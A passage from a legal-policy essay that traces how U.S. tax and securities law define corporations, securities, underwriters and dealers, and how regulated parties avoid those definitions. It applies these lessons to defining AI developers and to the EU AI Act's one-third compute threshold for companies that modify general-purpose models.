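| Free transfer of interests | A buyer could receive a share of the profits, but became a member only if all the others agreed | No |

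M had only two of the four features, so it was a partnership. The restrictions were little burden on a small group of owners, who might want a veto over new members anyway, but they were a greater burden on larger businesses. Hamill quotes a member of an American Bar Association subcommittee who thought LLCs would not be much use until the transfer problem was solved.

Before the 1988 ruling, fewer than a hundred businesses had registered as LLCs. By the end of 1996 the form had spread to every state, and the number of LLCs filing federal tax returns rose from 17,000 in 1993 to 119,000 in 1995. IRS lawyers encouraged people drafting state statutes to call them for advice. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 95-10* (1994) set out conditions for a partnership ruling, and Hamill expected them to make partnership status almost automatic. Because the agency applying the test was by then helping people to pass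 it, the LLC is hard to describe as avoidance.

### Letting businesses choose

The IRS's *Simplification of Entity Classification Rules* (1995), a notice issued with the Treasury, proposed to replace the test with a choice of tax status. States had changed their laws so much that a business without publicly traded shares could qualify as a partnership while being "virtually indistinguishable from a corporation". Taxpayers and the IRS were still spending heavily on classification. Since the Wyoming ruling, the IRS had issued seventeen more rulings on individual state LLC statutes, along with many private letters. Small businesses might lack the expertise to get the status they wanted, and classifying a foreign business also required studying foreign law.

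The IRS's *Simplification of Entity Classification Rules* (1996) turned the idea into proposed regulations that May. The final version, also called *Simplification of Entity Classification Rules* (1996), took effect on 1 January 1997 and created the system lawyers call "check-the-box". Businesses incorporated under state law remain corporations, as do insurance companies, most publicly traded businesses and certain foreign companies, such as British public limited companies. Most others can choose their status on a form. If an American business of these files no form, the IRS treats it as a partnership if it has several owners, or disregards it and taxes the owner directly if it has only one. A business generally has to wait five years before it can change its choice again.

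Hamill supported the change because classification under the old test no longer reflected real differences between businesses. She expected the change to save money without reducing corporate tax revenue. But she doubted that the Treasury could make it without Congress, since the statute still required some associations to pay tax as corporations. Two federal appeals courts upheld the regulations in 2007.

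### Hybrid entities

The 1995 notice also warned that letting businesses choose their tax classification could encourage hybrid entities, which one country taxes as companies and another treats as partnerships or disregards. Suppose an American company owns a finance subsidiary in a country with no income tax. That subsidiary owns a factory company in a country with a 30% tax and lends it $100 million at 10% interest. The factory company deducts the $10 million of annual interest and saves $3 million in local tax.

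Under the American rules of the 1990s, the parent would normally have owed tax at once on interest that its finance subsidiary received from a related company in another country. At a rate of 35%, it would have owed $3.5 million, more than the factory company saved. From 1997 the parent could choose to have the United States disregard the factory company. For American tax purposes, the loan was then inside a single company, so there was no interest to tax. The factory's own country still allowed the deduction, so the group kept the $3 million in savings.

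Hybrids existed under the old test too. In a survey by the Tax Executives Institute (TEI), some members reported that they already treated German, French and British public companies as partnerships or branches for American tax purposes. The new regulations listed those types of company as automatic corporations, but many others could now file a form instead of paying for expensive legal work. Advisers soon promoted this option, for example in FindLaw's *Planning Opportunities Under New U.S. Tax Entity Classification Regulations*.

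In January 1998 the IRS announced plans to restrict the use of disregarded companies in this way. It withdrew them within months, after tax professionals and Congress objected. In 2006 Congress exempted many payments between related foreign companies from immediate American tax, and in 2025 it made the exemption permanent. The exemption makes it harder to say that such structures defeat the purpose of American law, but the country where the factory operates still loses revenue.

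### The cost of giving up a feature

When a test counts features, a business can avoid the classification by giving up the features it values least. Suppose a business with all four corporate features would lose $500,000 by giving up limited liability, $200,000 by giving up centralized management, $20,000 by giving up continuity and $10,000 by giving up free transfer. Under the 1960 test, it had to give up only two features to avoid corporate status. It could therefore give up continuity and free transfer, losing $30,000, even if limited liability were worth ten times as much.

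The 1987 rule for publicly traded partnerships is harder to avoid because it depends on one feature, public trading, and a business that gives that up loses an important way to raise money. A single feature is not enough, however, if people can easily satisfy the wording of the test. GHL's partnerships, for example, had a partner who was liable for their debts, but that partner had few assets.

The same calculation applies to proposals that would score AI models on several factors. If developers can easily drop a listed feature without making the model safer, including it in the score helps them avoid coverage. Equal weights and a published cutoff make it simple to work out the easiest way to do so. Leaving the weights to a regulator's judgement would turn the test back into a standard, as it was in *Morrissey*.

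AI law can't copy the Treasury's eventual solution, which was to let businesses choose their tax status. That worked because either the company and its shareholders or the partners would still be taxed. If a company could choose not to be an AI developer, nobody might have a duty to test its model. Two companies could perhaps choose which of them would be responsible, as long as the law held both responsible until they decided. Even then, they would have a reason to pick the one with less to lose. The IRS can also often collect unpaid tax years after a mistake, but a safety test run after an accident comes too late to prevent it.

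## Howey and the functional definitions of securities law

American tax law gave up its resemblance test for corporations, but securities law has kept a functional test since 1946. A company must normally register securities with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about its business before selling them to the public. A seller whose product falls outside the definition of a "security" avoids the expense of registration and disclosure.

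The Securities Act of 1933 defines "security" with a long list that includes familiar documents such as notes, stock and bonds. The list also includes the "investment contract", which has no standard form and which Congress did not define.

### The citrus groves

The W. J. Howey Company owned citrus groves in Lake County, Florida, and planted about 500 more acres each year. It kept half of the new groves and sold the rest in narrow strips, with no fences between them, to help pay for further planting. In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that an acre was a single row of 48 trees and that 31 of 42 buyers took less than five acres each, with an average of 1.33 acres.

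Many of the buyers were guests at a hotel that Howey owned beside the groves, and most lived outside Florida and knew nothing about growing fruit. Howey told them that a grove was not a feasible investment unless someone looked after it, and recommended its sister company. The sister company's contracts usually ran for ten years, and the buyer could not cancel. The company took full possession of the land, pooled the fruit from all the plots and paid each owner a share of the net profits. Buyers heard that profits had reached 20% in the 1943–44 season and that they could expect 10% a year over ten years.

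On paper, Howey was selling land and its sister company was selling farm services. Neither had registered anything with the SEC, and two lower courts saw no reason why they should have. The Supreme Court considered the documents together and held that the companies were offering investment contracts. Its definition has four elements:

1. a person invests money
2. in a common enterprise
3. and expects profits
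4. that come solely from the efforts of the promoter or someone else.

The plots were too small for anyone to farm profitably alone, so the deeds mainly determined each investor's share of one large business. It made no difference that the land had value of its own or that the business was not speculative.

The Court looked at "economic reality" instead of the documents for two reasons. State courts had already interpreted "investment contract" this way under older state laws, and the Court presumed that Congress had adopted their interpretation. A flexible definition also suited the Act's purpose, because promoters could keep inventing new documents for the same kind of scheme.

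Howey's motive was irrelevant, and even an honest mistake about the law was no defence. Justice Frankfurter dissented because he saw no evidence that the contracts were designed to evade the Act, and did not think Congress meant to cover innocent transactions because other people might misuse the same form. The trial record showed that every buyer had inspected the land first and that nine of the 51 had not hired the sister company. The majority answered that the Act prohibits unregistered offers as well as sales, so it was enough that Howey had offered the whole package to everyone.

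A definition of an AI developer modelled on *Howey* could cover the hiring firm that used prompts regardless of why it chose them, whereas its reason would matter under a test like Britain's general anti-abuse rule.

The word "solely" weakened the test because a promoter could avoid it by giving investors a small job. Glenn W. Turner Enterprises sold self-improvement courses with the right to earn commission on sales to other people. The buyers had to bring prospects to meetings, where the company's staff made the sale. In 1973 a federal appeals court refused to read "solely" literally and asked instead whether the promoter's efforts mattered most to the success of the business. Other courts have generally done the same.

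### When the label is enough

To get an apartment in Co-op City, a New York housing cooperative, a tenant had to buy 18 shares of "stock" per room at $25 each, or $1,800 for four rooms. A departing tenant had to offer the shares back at the same price. Building costs raised the average monthly charge from an estimated $23.02 per room to $39.68. Fifty-seven residents then sued for more than $30 million under the securities laws, claiming that a 1965 brochure had misled them.

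An appeals court let the case proceed, partly because the statute lists "stock" and the shares were called that. The Supreme Court reversed in *United Housing Foundation, Inc. v. Forman* (1975). The shares paid no dividends and could not rise in value, and each apartment had one vote no matter how many shares came with it. The tenants had bought them to get a place to live. The Court compared their low rent to food stamps and other subsidies, and did not consider it a profit from someone else's business efforts.

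In *Forman*, the Supreme Court used the economic reality test to exclude a transaction from securities law. The sellers in *Landreth Timber Co. v. Landreth* (1985) asked for the same treatment. Ivan Landreth and his sons had sold all the stock of their sawmill business to a group led by Samuel Dennis, a tax lawyer. The mill did badly, and the buyers' company sued for $2.5 million. The Landreths relied on the "sale of business" doctrine, which several lower courts had accepted. They argued that Dennis had bought a company to control, so he was not depending on anyone else's efforts and needed no protection as an investor.

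The Supreme Court ruled against the Landreths by eight votes to one. The shares were called "stock" and had all of stock's usual features, including dividends, voting rights in proportion to shares, and the capacity to rise in value. That was enough to make them securities, so a court did not need to examine the economics of the sale. The Court pointed out that the *Howey* test was designed to identify investment contracts, and that applying it to everything would make the other items on the statutory list superfluous.

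The majority also worried about uncertainty. Control can depend on the percentage sold, the number of buyers and any veto rights. Even in this case control was unclear, since the buyers owned the whole company but had kept Ivan Landreth on to help run the mill. Under the sale of business doctrine, the parties might not learn whether the securities laws applied until after a lawsuit. Justice Stevens replied in dissent that sellers choose between selling a company's stock and its assets for reasons unrelated to investor protection, such as tax. He thought some uncertainty was acceptable to keep the law to its purpose. McKinlay (1985), in *The Sale-of-Business Doctrine*, called the ruling a victory for "literalists" over "realists".

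But the form-based test in *Landreth* only adds to the law's coverage. A seller of ordinary stock can't escape securities law by arguing about economic substance, and a seller who avoids the word "stock" may still be offering an investment contract. An AI statute could likewise make a compute threshold sufficient but not necessary for coverage, with a functional test for models below it. Companies above the threshold would know they were covered, but those below it would still need legal advice.

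Notes, which are written promises to repay money, needed a different approach because people use them for purposes as different as getting a home mortgage and borrowing from thousands of savers to fund a company. The Farmer's Cooperative of Arkansas and Oklahoma had sold notes that holders could cash in at any time, and it went bankrupt in 1984. More than 1,600 people then held notes worth $10 million, according to the edited opinion in Lumen Learning's *What Is a Security?*. They sued the cooperative's auditor and won $6.1 million at trial, but lost on appeal because the court applied *Howey* and decided the notes were not securities.

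The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990) and adopted a "family resemblance" test. A court presumes that a note is a security unless it closely resembles something on a list of ordinary loans, such as consumer credit, a home mortgage or a bank loan for a company's day-to-day expenses. Courts judge the resemblance by four factors, which they can also use to add to the list.

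| Factor | What points towards a security | The cooperative's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Motives of buyer and seller | The seller is raising money for a business and the buyer wants a profit | The cooperative needed general funds, and buyers wanted the interest |
| Plan of distribution | People trade the notes commonly, for speculation or investment | The cooperative offered them to a broad section of the public |
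| Public expectations | The public reasonably sees the notes as investments | It advertised them as an "Investment Program" |
| Other protection | Nothing else, such as another regulator, reduces the risk | The notes had no collateral or insurance |

The auditor also relied on an exception for notes that mature within nine months, arguing that these notes had a very short term because a holder could demand payment at once. The Court disagreed because a holder could also wait years. Even with a precise limit of nine months, judges still had to decide how to measure a note's term.

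The presumption makes this test easier to apply than an open list of factors. Someone who issues an ordinary mortgage can find it on the list of exceptions, and someone who issues a new kind of note has to justify treating it as an exception. For AI, a legislature could presume that anyone who modifies a large model is its developer, then list ordinary changes that don't count. The list would need regular revision as techniques change.

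### Crypto-assets and the cost of a standard

A crypto-asset, or token, is an entry in a digital record that many computers maintain together. From about 2016, companies raised money by selling new tokens to the public. Many sellers said their tokens were more like software or arcade credits than shares, because holders could spend them on a network.

One of the earliest large token sales was by The DAO, an investment fund without directors whose rules ran as computer code. In 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, another crypto-asset, and a hacker then diverted about a third of it. The SEC (2017) concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, though it brought no charges. It reasoned that whether something is a security depends on economic realities, regardless of the terminology or technology used. Token holders could vote on projects, but the SEC found that their votes gave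 them little real control.

That December, the SEC stopped a token sale by Munchee, which ran an app for restaurant reviews. Munchee had planned to let people spend the tokens in its app. The SEC still classified them as securities, partly because Munchee had promoted them as investments to people who did not use the app.

In June 2018, William Hinman, who directed the SEC's corporate finance division, suggested that a token could stop being a security, saying that whether something is a security "is not static" (The D&O Diary, 2018). Latham & Watkins (2018) explain that people who buy tokens from a start-up usually depend on its founders and need information from them. If the network later becomes "sufficiently decentralized", buyers no longer expect any particular group to do the essential work, and there is less reason to require disclosure. Hinman thought bitcoin and ether had reached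 this stage.

Hinman offered about a dozen groups of questions to help companies decide whether a token sale was a securities transaction, such as whether the promoter had kept a stake, whether independent traders set the price, and whether people could buy tokens in amounts that matched their likely use. He gave no weights or cutoffs, and was speaking personally, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *SEC Director Makes Groundbreaking Speech about Blockchain Token Sales* (2018) notes. His questions were harder to manipulate than the feature count in the old corporate tax test, but a company could not be sure it had answered them correctly. Latham & Watkins told clients to keep assuming that token sales were securities transactions.

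The SEC sued Ripple Labs, the company behind the XRP token, in December 2020. Reed Smith's *One small step for Ripple, one big step for crypto* puts the sum at issue at more than $1.3 billion. On 13 July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres in New York divided Ripple's transactions into three groups and reached different results for the same token:

| Transactions | Value | Basis for the ruling | Investment contract? |
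|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales to institutions | $728.9 million | Buyers knew they were paying Ripple and expected it to use the money to raise XRP's value | Yes |
| Sales on exchanges | About $758 million | Buyers and sellers did not know each other's identity | No |
| Payments to employees and others | $609 million | Recipients had not invested money in Ripple | No |

Torres reasoned that people on an exchange could not have expected Ripple to use their money to generate a profit, because few of them were buying from Ripple, whose sales had made up less than 1% of worldwide XRP trading since 2017. The result was awkward for a law meant to protect the public, because it protected sophisticated institutions but not ordinary buyers on exchanges. Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court rejected the distinction in a case against another crypto company, Terraform Labs,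 because *Howey* had not distinguished between buyers in this way. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* also contrasts the ruling with three earlier crypto cases that the SEC had won.

In the Ripple case, Judge Torres refused to let the SEC appeal early. Holland & Knight's *The Latest from the World of Ripple and Its (Ripple) Effects* (2023) reports her explanation that other courts had applied the same test to different facts. This reasonably describes how a standard works, but it gave little help to other companies deciding how to sell tokens.

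Torres entered the final judgment on 7 August 2024, ordering Ripple to pay a penalty of $125,035,150 and not to violate the registration rules again. According to Fenwick's *SEC v. Ripple Decision Makes Waves in Digital Assets Enforcement*, the SEC did not get an order for Ripple to surrender its profits, because it had not proved that investors suffered harm. Both sides appealed. They later agreed to reduce the penalty to $50 million if Torres would lift the order against future violations, but PYMNTS's *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals* reports that she refused. The SEC's *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025) records that both sides dropped their appeals on 7 August 2025, which ended the case and left the judgment in force.

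The dispute had lasted more than four and a half years. Bloomberg Government's *Ripple's Garlinghouse Says SEC Dropped Landmark Crypto Case* (2025) reports the chief executive's estimate that Ripple had spent over $150 million on its defence, more than the penalty. The vagueness of the test doesn't account for all of that cost, because the sums at stake and Ripple's decision to fight also contributed. But a smaller company could not have paid it and might have had to settle or abandon its product.

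### What Congress and the SEC changed

The SEC abandoned several other crypto cases in early 2025, after the change of president. Congress then passed the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It regulates payment stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, and provides that those from approved issuers are not securities. A day earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act, by 294 votes to 134 and sent it to the Senate. The House version would divide supervision between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. It would also turn Hinman's idea of decentralization into statutory criteria, including a 20% limit on the tokens that insiders may hold. A precise limit would be easier to follow than Hinman's questions, but insiders could satisfy it by transferring tokens to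 friendly holders unless the law also covered those arrangements.

In November 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins proposed sorting tokens into categories and said that an investment contract can end once the promoter has kept its promises or clearly failed to. The SEC issued a formal interpretation along these lines in March 2026. It separates the token from the contract under which someone sells it, much as the Supreme Court separated the land in *Howey* from the wider scheme. Most tokens used on a working network are not securities in themselves, but a promoter can still sell them through an investment contract. The interpretation gives companies more guidance than they had in 2018, but it does not replace *Howey*. Courts may disagree with it, and a later commission may withdraw it.

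The crypto cases also show that when legal status depends on what something does, it can change after the product is sold, and the company may not know exactly when. AI raises the same problem because a model's abilities can change after release as other people build new software around it. A functional definition of a developer would therefore need to set an assessment date or say what kind of change requires a new assessment.

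### Counting shareholders of record

*Howey* determines what counts as a security. Other rules determine which companies and people the securities laws regulate, and one of these depends on a simple count. Since 1964, a sufficiently large private company has had to publish regular financial reports once it has too many shareholders "of record" (broadly, people whose names appear on the company's own list), even if it has never sold shares to the public. For decades the limit was 500.

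Suppose a company has 498 shareholders on its list, and 700 more people want to invest. If they buy shares directly, the company has 1,198 holders of record and must publish reports. If they instead invest through a fund that buys the shares, the fund counts as one holder. The company then has 499 holders of record and no duty to report, although the same 1,198 people have money in it.

Goldman Sachs planned a fund of this kind for Facebook in January 2011. Goldman and a Russian investment firm, Digital Sky Technologies, had just invested $500 million in Facebook at a valuation of $50 billion. Goldman offered its wealthy clients up to $1.5 billion of shares through a special-purpose vehicle, an entity created only to hold an investment. The reported minimum was $2 million per client, so as many as 750 people could have taken part while Facebook added one holder to its list of shareholders.

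Under SEC Rule 12g5-1(b)(3), if a company knows, or has reason to know, that a form of ownership is being used "primarily to circumvent" the reporting requirement, the SEC counts the beneficial owners of the securities as holders of record. This rule is more specific than the economic substance doctrine in tax law because it states both the forbidden purpose and how the SEC will count holders when it finds that purpose.

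The word "primarily" makes the rule difficult to enforce. Goldman could have argued that a vehicle was a convenient way to manage many clients' investments, and Facebook could have argued that it preferred to deal with one shareholder. Either explanation might have been true even if both companies also welcomed the lower shareholder count. Nobody tested these arguments in court. On 17 January 2011 Goldman withdrew the offer from American clients, saying that intense media attention might conflict with the limits on advertising a private sale. It raised $1 billion from foreign clients instead. Facebook said it expected to pass 500 holders that year anyway and to begin public reporting by the end of April 2012.

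Congress raised the limit in the JOBS Act, which President Obama signed on 5 April 2012. A company now has to report when it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests for experienced or wealthy investors. The new count leaves out employees who received their shares as pay under certain plans. Facebook went public the following month, too late for the higher limit to affect it.

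The JOBS Act changed the threshold but still counted only shareholders of record. Congress also asked the SEC whether it needed more power to enforce the circumvention rule, and in October 2012 SEC staff said that existing powers were adequate. Counting everyone with a financial interest would have made the Goldman structure pointless, but it would also have been harder, because investors commonly hold shares through brokers and a company may not know who they are or when they trade.

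An AI law could similarly direct the regulator to combine the compute totals of affiliates that split a training run to stay below a threshold. The rule would work better if it depended on common control, which the regulator can check in records, than if the regulator had to prove that avoidance was the primary motive.

### Underwriters and resale

The Securities Act defines an underwriter as anyone who buys securities from the issuer "with a view to" distributing them, sells them on the issuer's behalf, or takes part in either activity. This definition is much broader than the common understanding of an underwriter as a bank that helps a company sell its shares. Someone can become an underwriter without a licence, a fee or any intention of entering the securities business.

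This definition prevents a company from using a private sale to reach the public without registration. A company may sell unregistered shares privately to one experienced investor, who can ask for whatever information they need. If that investor immediately resells the shares to 500 members of the public, those buyers need the disclosures that the company avoided. The investor is therefore an underwriter, and the resale normally requires registration.

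Courts have applied the definition of an underwriter to organizations that would not ordinarily be called underwriters. In 1941 a federal appeals court ruled that the Chinese Consolidated Benevolent Association, a community group in New York, was an underwriter of Chinese government bonds. The association had urged people to buy the bonds and forwarded their money, but it had no contract with China and earned nothing. A 1960 ruling treated two banks as underwriters because of shares they had accepted as collateral for a loan. The shares were in a film company and were unregistered, and the banks sold them on a stock exchange when the borrower failed to repay. The banks wanted their money back, but the public still received shares without the required disclosure.

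The phrase "with a view to" was hard to apply because it depended on what buyers intended when they acquired the shares. An investor who sold after a year might claim that an illness or a change in the market had altered the original plan. In 1972 the SEC introduced Rule 144 to give people a more definite way to resell safely. The current version generally requires outside investors to hold unregistered shares for six months if the company publishes regular reports, or a year if it does not. It also limits how much company insiders can sell in any three months.

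Rule 144 does not replace the statutory definition. Someone who sells sooner than its timetable allows may still show that they are not an underwriter, and someone who follows the timetable as part of a scheme to evade registration loses the rule's protection. Most people can follow the timetable, leaving the functional definition for unusual cases. Tax law reached a similar arrangement when judges added the economic substance doctrine to detailed rules, but in securities law the broad definition came before the numbers. This order may suit AI law if legislators can describe the conduct they want to cover before they know enough to choose a good number.

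### The dealer rule

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a dealer as someone in the business of buying and selling securities for their own account. It excludes people who trade for themselves but "not as a part of a regular business", whom lawyers call traders. Dealers must register with the SEC and follow rules on matters such as capital and record-keeping.

By the 2010s, firms using fast computer programs had become some of the largest participants in the market for US government debt. Without registering as dealers, many did what dealers traditionally do. Suppose a firm offers all day to buy a bond at $99.98 and sell it at $100.02. It earns four cents whenever it completes both trades, and it provides what is called liquidity, because other investors can trade with it immediately. The firm may have no customers, but if it withdraws suddenly, the market can become unstable.

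On 6 February 2024 the SEC voted three to two for a rule that covered such firms. Under the rule, a firm was a dealer if its regular pattern of trading had "the effect of providing liquidity" to others, whatever the firm's purpose. A firm met this test if it regularly offered to buy and sell the same security at or near the best prices, or if it earned most of its revenue from the gap between buying and selling prices or from payments that exchanges make for supplying liquidity. The rule exempted people and firms with less than $50 million in assets, and the SEC estimated that it might bring in as many as 43 firms.

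An earlier draft also included a numerical test for government securities, based on monthly trading of $25 billion. The SEC dropped it after objections that a firm could exceed that amount without acting like a dealer. The final rule was closer to the activity that concerned the SEC, but critics complained that ordinary investors could also supply liquidity. A hedge fund that often traded the same bond might do so as a by-product of its strategy. Crypto groups worried about people who deposit tokens in automated trading pools, since they supply liquidity without necessarily seeing themselves as running a business.

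Hedge fund and crypto associations challenged the rule in two lawsuits in Texas. On 21 November 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled for them in both and vacated the rule, so that it no longer applied to anyone. He held that the SEC had exceeded its authority under the Exchange Act. He reasoned that people in 1934 understood dealers to be businesses that served customers by buying and selling for them. Congress had deliberately left traders out of the definition, but the SEC's rule would have turned many of them into dealers because of how their trades affected the market. Under his reading, the statute defined dealers by the business they were in, and the SEC could not define them by their effects on the market instead.

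In February 2024, in *SEC v. Almagarby*, a federal appeals court in Atlanta had read the statute differently on one point. It held that a man who bought small companies' debt, converted it into shares and quickly sold them was a dealer, even though he had no customers. The decision still depended on how he ran his business and did not establish that providing liquidity was enough to make someone a dealer.

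O'Connor objected that the SEC, rather than Congress, had written this effects-based definition, so the ruling does not show that such definitions are unworkable. Congress could itself define a dealer by the effect of their trading, just as a legislature could define an AI developer by the effect of a modification. An agency that adopted such a definition under a narrower statute could face the same challenge as the SEC. The SEC appealed in January 2025 but withdrew the appeal in February, after its leadership had changed, so the appeals court never decided whether O'Connor was right.

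## The EU's one-third compute rule for companies that modify models

A Texas judge struck down the SEC's definition of a dealer because he thought Congress had already written a narrower one. The European Commission had more freedom to decide who becomes the provider of a modified AI model, because EU legislators had said almost nothing about it. The Commission adopted a functional test and added a compute figure to make the test easier to use.

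### What the Act leaves open

The AI Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Under Article 3(3), the provider is whoever develops or commissions such a model and places it on the market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity.

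The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to several arrangements. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider. If a consortium has a model developed, its coordinator is usually the provider. A company's internal use of a model can also count as placing it on the market, if that use is essential to a service the company sells or affects people's rights in the EU.

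The definition doesn't settle what happens when a second company changes a model that is already on the market. The law's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at its start, partly address this. Under Recital 97, a modification can produce a new model, and Recital 109 would limit a modifier's duties to the modification itself, but neither specifies how large a change has to be.

In a draft of April 2025, quoted by PYMNTS, the Commission called when a modifier becomes a provider "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications", because so many organizations and individuals modify other people's models. It first proposed a fixed threshold. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a modifier would have become a provider by using more than about 3 × 10^21 operations, whatever the size of the original model.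 The Commission replaced this with a threshold relative to the original model's compute in the final guidelines, which it published in July 2025 and formally adopted in November with different paragraph numbers.

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

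### The test and the one-third indicator

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it makes a "significant change" to how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it carries. Systemic risk is danger that is specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the EU market, public safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

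The Commission does not define "significant". Instead it gives an "indicative criterion", which is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. It chose a relative figure because the same modification costs more on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (mostly weights) multiplied by the amount of training data. For a model with *N* parameters, original training data *D* and modification data *d*, the comparison is therefore

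(*N* × *d*) ÷ (*N* × *D*) = *d* ÷ *D*.

When both rounds of training work in the same way, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer, whatever the model's size. The Commission wanted to treat large and small models equally. Under a fixed compute threshold, a company modifying a large model would have become a provider after training on much less additional data than a company modifying a small one.

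Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^23 operations for this model. The one-third threshold is therefore 4 × 10^22 operations. If a publisher then trains the model on 1 trillion tokens of Finnish text, it uses 6 × 10^22 operations, half the original amount. This exceeds the threshold, so the Commission would expect the publisher to be a provider.

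The first of the two hiring firms, which fine-tuned a model on 10,000 past decisions, falls far below the one-third threshold. If each decision takes 2,000 tokens and the firm goes through them five times, it trains on 100 million tokens and uses 6 × 10^18 operations, or 0.005% of the original compute. The firm is still the provider of its hiring system, but a 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for such high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

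Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute went into the original, because its developer keeps the figure secret. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model that generates language, images or video to be general-purpose.

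The fallback is usually stricter than the ordinary rule. If a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations, a modifier who knows this can use up to 10^26 before reaching the threshold, whereas one who can't find out reaches it at a thirtieth of that amount. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure or estimate it, but it also means the original developer's secrecy can expose modifiers to duties. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a firm that puts its modification at 30% of the original compute could really have used 39%, which is above the one-third threshold, even if it knew the original figure exactly.

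### What a modifier has to do

For most models, a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Commission reasoned that a modification above the one-third threshold probably involves enough new data to matter to copyright holders and enough change to matter to companies that build on the model.

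The duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

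The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold and described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". It expects more companies to meet the criterion as the compute used for modifications grows.

### Small changes with large effects

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Fine-tuning may need only 1,000 examples, and it can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also warns that fine-tuning below the one-third threshold can give a model different biases and risks.

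The significant-change test already covers at least some of these cases in principle. Removing a model's refusals could greatly increase its systemic risk, however little compute it took, and the Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases. But its guidelines are less clear about modifiers than about models. The Commission expressly recognizes exceptions on both sides of the compute figure it uses to define a general-purpose model, but gives no similar explanation for modifiers. The wording "only if" also makes a significant change necessary without making clear that it is enough.

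The Commission's public explanations also differ. The AI Act Service Desk's questions and answers, in use in 2026, repeat the significant-change test and present one third as an indicator. But in separate answers about the guidelines, the Commission tells companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack's report on a Commission briefing, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, also presented the figure as the rule. A company below that threshold could reasonably object if the Commission later treated it as a provider. Similarly, in the American tax case *Larson*, judges counted corporate features even though they thought weighing them would give a different answer.

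The counting method creates another gap. If a model has no systemic risk, only the compute that directly contributes to updating its parameters counts. If it does have systemic risk, the total also includes compute used to improve its capabilities in other ways, such as generating artificial training data. A developer that generates 100 examples and keeps ten must count the compute for all 100. But it need not count the compute used to generate artificial data that is publicly accessible, because the Commission thinks such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

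Suppose a systemic-risk model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold for modifiers is 10^25. A company uses 4 × 10^24 operations to generate training examples and 8 × 10^24 to train the model on them, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. If it publishes the examples, the countable total appears to fall to 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, even though the resulting model is identical. Here too, the Commission can use the significant-change test, which depends on what happened to the model and not on who can download the data.

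Some proposals, including a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and a test by the scholars Hacker and Holweg, would measure changes in a model's behaviour directly. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but defends it as fairly easy to estimate, which matters to small companies that need to know before they start training whether the rule will cover them.

When a modifier stays below the one-third threshold and does not become a provider, somebody still has to update the model's documentation. The law firm Orrick infers that this remains the original provider's job, but notes that the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed. It recommends contracts that require modifiers to report changes and allow audits. Such contracts suit a company with a few paying customers. They are less practical for a model that anyone can download,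 and too many restrictions could make its developer lose the Act's partial exemption for open-source models.

Orrick also thinks that a licensee becomes the provider if it releases the modified model under its own name, even if the modification falls below the one-third threshold. If that is right, the threshold protects far fewer companies than the Commission's explanations suggest. This would matter to companies such as Cursor, which built its Composer models on the existing model Kimi K2.5. Orrick bases its view on the EU's general guide to product rules, but the passage the Commission quotes from it concerns products that have undergone "important changes or overhauls", not a change of name. The Commission has not clearly resolved the point.

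### Changes that add up

Suppose three unrelated firms modify the 10-billion-parameter model in turn, and each uses 3.6 × 10^22 operations. That is 30% of the original compute, so no firm exceeds the one-third threshold. Together they use 90% of the original compute, and if the third firm had done all the work itself, it would have become a provider.

The guidelines don't explain whether "the original model" means the first model in the chain or the one each firm received. The second reading would make the problem worse. After the first firm's work, the model's total training compute is 1.56 × 10^23 operations, so the second firm could use up to 5.2 × 10^22.

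A single firm could also divide a large modification into stages. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add these together, and advises companies to keep a running total. The Commission could treat the stages as one modification, as American courts do under the step transaction doctrine. This would be harder with three unrelated firms, because they had no common plan. The last firm's own change may have been modest even though the finished model is very different from the first, and a test applied to one modification at a time does not account for that.

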